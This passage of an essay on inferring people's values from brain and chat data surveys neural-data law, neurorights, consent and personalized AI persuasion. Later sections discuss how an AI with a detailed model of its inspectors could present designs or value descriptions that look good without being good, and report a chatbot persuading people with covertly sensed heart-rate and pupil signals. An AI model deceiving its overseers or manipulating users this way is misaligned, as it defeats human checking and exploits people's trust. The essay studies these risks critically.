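
The EU's AI Act distinguishes more sharply between sources of data. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and systems that sort individuals by political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs. Both bans apply only when the system uses biometric data, which the act defines as data about someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics that results from technical processing. Brain recordings appear to fit this definition, but text does not, and according to the European Commission's guidelines, an AI that infers emotions from what people write falls outside the ban. An employer in the EU could therefore be breaking the AI Act if it used a brain-recording headset to find out which employees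 hold a certain religious belief, but would mainly face limits from data protection and employment law if it used their chats.

International bodies have mostly issued guidance. UNESCO adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025, and *From Data Privacy To Mental Privacy* (Debnath, 2026) describes it as the first at a global level. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts* (2026) points out that it contains no enforceable prohibitions, so it would not stop either company. The same article finds a tension in its reliance on informed consent, because people may not understand what a program can infer about their mental states. The committee that oversees the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, Convention 108, has drafted guidelines on neural data. The modernised treaty gives special protection to data that reveal political opinions or religious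 and other beliefs, which would in principle cover both models.

| Law | Values model built from brain recordings | Same model built from chat logs |
|---|---|---|
| California | Recordings are sensitive. The model is personal information, and sensitive if it reveals religious or philosophical beliefs | Personal information, and sensitive on the same condition |
| Colorado | Neural-data rules apply only to identification; general privacy law applies | General privacy law only |
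| Montana's neural-data act | Possibly, but only if the company also deals in genetic data | No |
| Connecticut | Recordings are sensitive; the model arguably is | Only as ordinary personal data, unless it reveals a listed category |
| Vermont (from 2028) | As in Connecticut, with strict limits on reuse | As in Connecticut |
| Delaware (from 2027) | Recordings are sensitive, and so are inferences that reveal a listed category | Inferences that reveal a listed category are sensitive |
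| Chile's constitution | Probably | Probably not under the 2021 amendment |
| EU data protection law | Yes, with extra protection if it reveals certain beliefs | Yes, on the same condition |
| EU AI Act's bans | Yes, for certain uses | No |
| UNESCO's recommendation | Guidance only | No enforceable limit |

### The dispute over neurorights

Chile's amendment came out of a campaign for *neurorights*, new human rights meant to protect the brain and mind. *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (Ienca and Andorno, 2017) proposed four: mental privacy, cognitive liberty (the right to use or refuse neurotechnology), mental integrity (protection from harmful interference with the brain), and psychological continuity (protection of a person's sense of who they are). Yuste and the Neurorights Foundation campaign for a different list, which includes mental privacy,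 personal identity, free will, fair access to mental enhancement, and protection from biased algorithms.

Supporters of an explicit right argue that existing rights developed before anyone could measure thoughts. Freedom of thought, for instance, mostly concerned pressure on what people believed and said. A court would have to extend that right to cover brain scans, and might refuse. They say an explicit right would settle the question and push legislatures to act before companies have built their businesses on brain data.

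In *Novel Neurorights* (2022), the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz argues that adding rights too freely weakens the ones people already have, and that the proposals on Yuste's list are poorly defined and treat the brain as though it were the whole person. For example, philosophers have disagreed for centuries about what free will is, so a judge would struggle to say when a company had violated a right to it. Bublitz would rather develop the existing rights to freedom of thought and mental integrity.

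The Emotiv case partly supports both sides of the debate over neurorights. The court cited the new amendment but also relied on the constitution's older protection of privacy and on Chile's data protection law, so Girardi might well have won without a neuroright. But a lower court had rejected his complaint, and the Supreme Court might not have looked so closely at a headset's terms of use if the amendment had not drawn attention to brain data.

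Vermont's law is an example of how little a declaration of rights can do by itself. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) recognises rights to mental and neural data privacy, freedom of thought, and protection from unauthorised changes to "mental functions critical to personality". According to Cooley, the legislature removed the enforceable standards in the original bill. The act now requires an advisory council to recommend protections and definitions by January 2027.

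*Integrating mental privacy within data protection laws* takes a position between creating new human rights and leaving the law unchanged. It argues for specific legislation on neural data, like the rules many countries have for genetic data. The American states have done roughly this. Whether such legislation makes sense depends on whether brain data carries risks that other data does not. *Neural Data and Mental Privacy* argues that it does, but treats this as only the first step in justifying new law, because existing rules might be able to handle those risks.

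Critics of the state laws doubt that it is worth distinguishing neural data from other data. Victory thinks the distinction encourages people to exaggerate what neurotechnology can do, and that someone's heart rate, speech or browsing history can reveal the same things. Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, considers protection for neural data necessary but far from sufficient, since companies can learn so much about mental activity from other data. He also criticises laws that cover only the central nervous system, which is the opposite of TechNet's complaint about California's bill. Solove's position is stronger if the aim is to protect the mind. Pupil size and heart rate reveal little about complex thoughts, but they can show that somebody is aroused or afraid, and Krajbich's group thought pupil size might work as a value signal.

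The critics have a point about Fred's two models. If both reach the same conclusions about him, it is hard to see why a company should be freer to sell the one made from his chats. But Fred could leave things out of his chats, while he did not choose most of what his headset recorded, as with the participants whose implants picked up their silent counting. The keyword that Kunz's group tested as a lock on inner speech restores some of that choice, but no consumer law requires anything like it. There is a good case for stricter rules on collecting brain recordings, and a weaker one for stricter rules on the conclusions drawn from them.

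The main alternative is to regulate data by how it is used. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026) argues for this partly because rules that restrict every brain recording, regardless of purpose, could harm basic research. A rule against screening job applicants for their political beliefs, for example, would cover scans, chats and questionnaires, but would not restrict a laboratory studying vision. Regulation by use would be harder to enforce, because an inspector can see that an employer is making people wear headsets, but a program that reads their messages and scores their loyalty has no visible signs.

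## Consent, manipulation and safeguards

Many rules on brain data depend on the person's consent. Consent to having one's values inferred would be valid only if the person understood what the process might find, was free to refuse, and could withdraw even after someone had trained a model on the data. These conditions are all harder to meet than they are for a blood test or a survey.

### What valid consent would require

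A patient who has a cholesterol test knows what kind of result to expect. Fred might agree to have his values inferred, expecting to hear about his love of diamonds, and learn that he hates Steve and made up his reason for wanting to kill Steve. Nobody could have warned him, because nobody knew. A consent form could say only that the process may reveal things he would rather not know.

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) reports a mild version of this surprise. Twenty people texted a chatbot called Day for about a month. Its instructions were to act like a curious friend, and they did not mention values. An AI then inferred each person's values from the chats, and the researchers showed people the results. Everyone had signed a consent form, yet some felt exposed, and one said that all along "Day was taking notes". Seventy percent said that seeing their conversations analysed did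 not make them uneasy, but 85 percent worried about companies building profiles of people's values. Evidently, agreeing to the inference in a university study does not mean agreeing to it elsewhere.

Recordings make informed consent harder still, because researchers with later software may learn more from them than anyone could when the person agreed. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures from brain activity, notes that the decoders were trained on data from people who had consented to an experiment on seeing. It suggests that consent forms state whether researchers may apply the resulting models to imagined content. *Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI* (2026) likewise asks researchers to consider what kinds of mental content may be decodable.

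Reusing old recordings is normal and often valuable. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026), for example, uses three existing datasets and no new participants. But a consent form cannot describe analyses invented after it was signed. Researchers can ask for permission to run any future analysis, which is hardly informed consent, or ask again before each new kind of inference. Asking again means keeping people's contact details linked to their recordings, which makes the recordings easier to trace to them.

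*Dynadiff* (2025), which decodes pictures from fMRI, describes consent as a technical necessity as well as an ethical one, because unwilling people can disrupt a decoder. That protection is weakening because, as *Seeing Without Seeing* observes, a method that needs less data from a person also reduces what that person has to agree to.

Consent also depends on what a person would lose by refusing. An employee who would lose a promotion by refusing a headset is not free to refuse it. Under Yudkowsky's full proposal, a person would lose much more by refusing. If the AI acts on the wishes of everyone it has read, a person who refuses has no say in what it does with the world.

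Withdrawing consent is simplest when a company keeps a separate model of each person, because it can delete that person's model and recordings. If the company trained one model on many people's data, deleting one person's recordings does not remove what the model learned from them. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without that person's data, which may cost as much as the original training. Other people may also depend on the data by then. For instance, the decoders that Tang and Huth transferred to new people would be useless without the reference volunteers' data. Deletion also does not reverse decisions that an employer or a court has already made.

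### People who never agreed

An AI that served the volition of all humanity would need information about billions of people, most of whom have never heard of the idea. Some, such as infants and people with advanced dementia, cannot consent. Others appear in data that someone else provided. One of Yun's participants talked to Day about her mother's politics and another about his roommate's habits, and an AI could use such remarks to build a profile of a person who never consented.

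Leaving out everyone who refuses would respect their choice but bias the result. Suppose the AI wants to know whether people would accept monitoring in their homes to prevent violence. Seventy percent of the population lets the AI read them, and 60 percent of these people would accept the monitoring. Of the 30 percent who refuse to be read, only 20 percent would accept it. Support in the whole population is therefore

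(0.7 × 60) + (0.3 × 20) = 48 percent.

An AI that estimates public opinion by observing people could infer a clear majority where there is none if many people on one side refuse to be observed. This error is especially likely when the question is whether AI may infer people's values from their brain data, because people who object to that will often object to being observed at all.

To keep refusals from skewing their results, researchers usually try to make their volunteers representative. They choose people who match the population in age, income, religion and so on, or give more weight to groups with too few volunteers. These methods correct only for the characteristics researchers measure, so they don't help if a 60-year-old farmer who refuses differs from one who agrees mainly in how much he wants to be left alone.

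If we assume nothing about the people who refuse, anywhere from none to all of them might accept a proposal, so the range of uncertainty equals their share of the population. To match the four-point range in Yudkowsky's example forecast, the AI could leave out no more than 4 percent of people.

Coarse population models need no brain recordings, because developers can build them from surveys and published text. They intrude less on each person but still raise the problem of consent. People who wrote the text did not agree to this use of it, and refusing gives a person little protection if an AI can guess their values from those of similar people who agreed. The guesses may also be poor. For example, digital twins got the public's view of deportations badly wrong.

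Asking people directly gives them the most control, because they know what they are revealing and can skip a question. However, *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that asking people about their preferences helps to form them. For example, people look more favourably on a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the figures are equivalent. Direct questions also collect decisions, which Yudkowsky wanted to get beyond. Still, if the purpose is to learn whether people accept being read, consent requires their decision.

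### Letting inferred wishes decide

The remaining answer is to let people's volition decide whether the AI may scan them. If Fred would agree to a scan once he understood it, perhaps the AI may scan him. But if the AI scans him to find out whether he would agree, it has already done what needed permission, and finding that he would agree cannot authorise that scan.

Yudkowsky considered a similar case, in which the AI learns to predict people and then predicts that they "wouldn't want to be predicted by a mere machine without an immortal soul". He thought a well-designed system would need no special rule for this. If people's extrapolated wishes opposed the scheme, the system would replace itself with something they did want, or shut down. Either step would stop the AI from acting on its predictions, but only after it had made them.

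His own rule about the order of questions shows how to avoid the circle. An AI has to start with Fred as he is, ask what he would choose if he knew more, and go on from there. It cannot start by asking how a wiser Fred would define wisdom, because it would first need a definition of "wiser". For consent, the AI could start with what Fred has willingly told it, use this to explain a scan in terms he cares about, and then ask whether he agrees to it. This works only if his spoken answer determines whether the scan happens. Otherwise, the AI could scan him after he refused because it had guessed from his emails that he would agree.

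Yudkowsky might have accepted some intrusion without consent. He had once rejected even the smallest effect on a person without it, but by 2004 he was no longer sure, and he thought that people affecting each other without permission was a deep part of human life. However, he was discussing what an AI might do to people, and his argument applies to reading their minds only if that is a small enough intrusion. People disagree about whether it is, and the AI cannot settle the disagreement by reading their minds.

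### When the inference and the person disagree

Suppose an AI has a model of Fred's values, and Fred says the model is wrong. In Yudkowsky's view, human helpers should go no further than a friend would readily accept. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it" for them. Yudkowsky allowed exceptions that society recognises, such as parents and children.

He did not apply the same rule to an AI. In his example, a genie warns Fred that his wish is dangerous, then grants it when Fred indignantly insists. He saw little moral difference between giving Fred such a genie and shooting him. Genies are not human, he wrote, so "different precautions apply".

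The example is a good reason for a powerful AI not to grant every wish, but a much weaker reason for it to do things to Fred over his objections on the grounds that he secretly wants them. An AI might lack the human urge to meddle, but the company that runs it may have a financial reason to meddle. Some refusals don't require a theory of Fred's volition, because an AI can refuse to help him kill Steve simply to protect Steve.

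Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to be cautious about saying yes and to "listen carefully for 'no'", especially when a conclusion was far from anything people now understand. If our distant future selves would probably love cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, the AI would have reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake now. He later demoted this rule, but it still suggests that when an inference contradicts what someone says they want, the AI could sensibly pause and explain. When Fred asks for box A, the AI can tell him where the diamond is and let him choose again.

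Yun's participants showed that explaining does not always help a person find the truth. The AI answered a 57-question survey of values on each person's behalf. Its answers matched the person's exactly 30 percent of the time and came within one point on a six-point scale 64 percent of the time. When people compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 75 percent preferred the one based on their own survey answers, and 25 percent preferred the AI's. Some people had misread survey questions, and one thought she had chosen middling answers out of cultural habit. An inference can therefore reveal errors in a person's first answers.

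One man had rated the security and stability of his country at 5 out of 6, but the AI rated it at 2 because he had never mentioned it, treating his silence as indifference. After reading this explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He seems to have given up his own answer because the explanation sounded reasonable. Yun and colleagues call this automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. Another participant, by contrast, laughed when the AI decided that he cared little about wealth partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab.

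So if Fred agrees with the AI after hearing its explanation, his agreement may show only that the explanation was persuasive. Researchers could measure this by giving some people an equally fluent case for the opposite conclusion and counting how many accept it. Until someone can tell insight from persuasion, people who have seen the evidence and had time to think should have the final say in matters that mainly affect them. They will sometimes be wrong, but they can change their minds later, whereas an AI that overrules them has no comparable way to discover its mistake.

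### Detailed models and manipulation

Kumar and Garrabrant, then at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a broader safety objection in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They argued that an AI that models people well is close in design to one that manipulates them. Knowing what mistakes people make and what they overlook is as useful for deceiving them as for helping them.

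Kumar and Garrabrant imagine asking an AI to design a city's transit system. If the AI knows about trains and roads but nothing about the people who will inspect its design, a design that looks good to them probably is good. If it also has a model of the inspectors, it may have found a design that looks good to them but works badly. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, where a high score means less if the student studied old exams instead of the subject. The problem is worse when the AI is describing Fred's values and Fred is the inspector, because a detailed model of Fred also predicts which descriptions he would accept.

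Programming mistakes are also more dangerous in an AI built around human preferences. A plus sign where there should be a minus would make a puzzle-solving AI fail at puzzles, but it could make an AI built around preferences pursue whatever people most want to avoid. And if an AI acts on an accurate list of people's values, anyone trying to extort something from it would know to threaten the things on that list.

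Arbital describes a design, the *behaviorist genie*, that would avoid much of this. "Genie" here means an AI that carries out particular tasks on command, and "behaviorist" refers to the psychologists who declined to discuss what goes on inside the mind. The AI could understand materials and machines in any depth, but could model minds only in ways its designers had approved. This would make it less able to manipulate its programmers and less likely to create simulated people by accident.

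Such a safeguard would be hard to build because the AI would need a reliable way to notice whenever it was starting to model a human. This would include modelling anything that humans partly affect, which in a city is nearly everything. Christiano commented that the idea was so unlikely to matter that it wasn't worth attention while more urgent problems remained.

The main objection to both proposals is that a helpful AI needs some model of people. Kumar and Garrabrant accept much of this. Even the transit system task involves passengers' needs, and an AI that knows nothing about what people mean will follow badly worded instructions literally. Arbital concedes that the behaviorist genie's restriction would block obvious ways of learning human values. The genie is therefore an alternative to reading people's minds and cannot make mind-reading safe.

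The reply does not show how detailed the model has to be. To bring lemonade to a friend who asked for orange juice, you need to know that people ask for drinks because they are thirsty, but you don't need to know anything about your friend's childhood or fears. An AI could do much useful work with a model of people in general and whatever each user chose to tell it.

### Persuasion by AI that has personal information

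Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude already let users enter their interests and values, and they also store memories about users, as *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes. Several experiments have tested whether personal information makes an AI more persuasive, and their results conflict.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) reports debates involving 900 people. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than human debaters 64.4 percent of the time, excluding cases where the two were equally persuasive. The information was basic, such as age, education and political affiliation, according to Gizmodo's *AI Gets Really Good at Debating When It Knows Who You Are*. Without it, GPT-4 did about as well as the humans. Both results compare GPT-4 with human debaters, so they only indirectly measure what the personal information added.

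*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found that personalizing arguments had a very small effect. In the study, 19 language models discussed British political issues with 76,977 people. Some models received the person's initial opinion and reasons, and some also had demographic and political details. On a 100-point scale of agreement, this information moved people an extra 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalizing added more than 1 point. Telling a model to fill the conversation with facts and evidence added 2.29 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

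Personalized persuasion can also backfire. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), AI-written donation appeals raised more money when they fitted the recipient in one study but not in another. In both studies, appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. This suggests that a manipulator would need accurate information about the person.

None of these studies gave the AI anything like a detailed model of someone's mind, so they provide little evidence of how persuasive an AI with one would be. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) came a little closer by using signals from the body. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset and argued with a chatbot that took the opposite side. In half the conversations, the chatbot received data on changes in their heart rate and pupil size, and participants learned of this only halfway through the session.

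While the sensing was secret, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the signals and 2.33 without them. Over the whole session, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 53 percent of conversations with the signals (25 of 47) and 26 percent of those without (12 of 46). After people learned about the sensing, they rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but their opinions did not shift any less. One participant said that even then, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

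This result is striking, but the experiment was small and the signals may not fully explain it. The chatbot that received them was also told to work out the person's state and choose a suitable tone, and it asked fewer questions. A chatbot with the same instructions and a made-up heart rate might have done as well, but Wei and colleagues did not test this. They also don't claim that the chatbot recognised emotions accurately.

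An AI can also influence people without arguing. Kanwal and Tran point out that recommendations and repeated use shape what people come to want. If an AI wrongly infers that Fred loves jazz and plays it to him for a year, he may come to love it, and its model of him will then appear accurate when tested.

### Comparing safeguards

The most common proposals for protecting people each deal with a different part of the problem.

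| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Processing on the person's own device | A company collecting or leaking raw recordings | An app on the device can still infer values and use them to influence the person |
| Keeping only the conclusion | Later programs finding more in old recordings | The conclusion may be the most sensitive part, and nobody can recheck it |
| Purpose limits | Openly reusing the data for hiring, advertising or politics | Vaguely worded purposes and secret misuse |
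| Deletion | Further use of the recordings and of a separate personal model | Copies, shared models and past decisions |
| A right to inspect and correct | Mistakes that the person knows nothing about | Persuasive mistakes, and corrections meant to flatter or mislead |

People can't ensure by themselves that their brain recordings stay on their device. *BrainPhone* (2026) reports that consumer headsets already pass raw EEG to other companies' apps, and describes an attack that uses such recordings to infer speech and identity. The countermeasures it proposes depend on headset makers and software platforms. Even if the recordings stay on the device, a chatbot running entirely on the headset could still manipulate the owner by using measurements of their pupils to choose its arguments.

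Some of these protections work against each other. If a company deletes Fred's recordings and keeps only the statement that he values loyalty over fairness, no later program can search the recordings for something else. But Fred also loses the evidence he would need to challenge the statement. This is a particular problem for brain data because there is no outside record to compare with the decoder's output, as *Seeing Without Seeing* notes of imagined pictures. One compromise is to give Fred the only copy of the recordings.

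Purpose limits come closest to preventing manipulation, because they can allow a company to use a model of Fred to recommend music but not to sell him a loan. Somebody has to check that the company complies. Wei and colleagues recommend a log of which signals the AI received, when it received them and what instructions it had, so that outsiders can investigate. They also want a visible sign whenever an AI is using such signals, and an off switch that removes the signals and the instructions for using them. Because the service would keep running with the signals off, people would be much freer to refuse.

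Jayalath and Parker Jones propose a stricter limit, under which practical speech decoders should decode only signals people provide on purpose. If this rule covered all brain data, it would prevent most of the harms in this section. It would also end most attempts to read values from the brain, since researchers are interested in value signals largely because people do not produce them on purpose.

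The right to inspect and correct an inference does the most to give the person's own account the same weight as the inference. Yun and colleagues want people to be able to see, limit and revoke what an AI infers about their values. They suggest that explanations include the AI's uncertainty, the remarks it relied on and the case for a different conclusion, so that people are less likely to accept a mistake just because the explanation is well written.

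Yudkowsky would have objected to part of this. He thought that an AI serving humanity's volition should not argue with people or even show them its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. He also preferred that his own choices not affect the extrapolation in a way he understood well enough to manipulate. Manipulation is a fair concern when many people's values decide something together, since anyone who can edit their profile can exaggerate to get their way, like the free riders in Krajbich's experiment. A system could keep both the inference and the person's correction. But if people cannot see the reasoning at all, they cannot tell when the AI has mistaken their silence for indifference.
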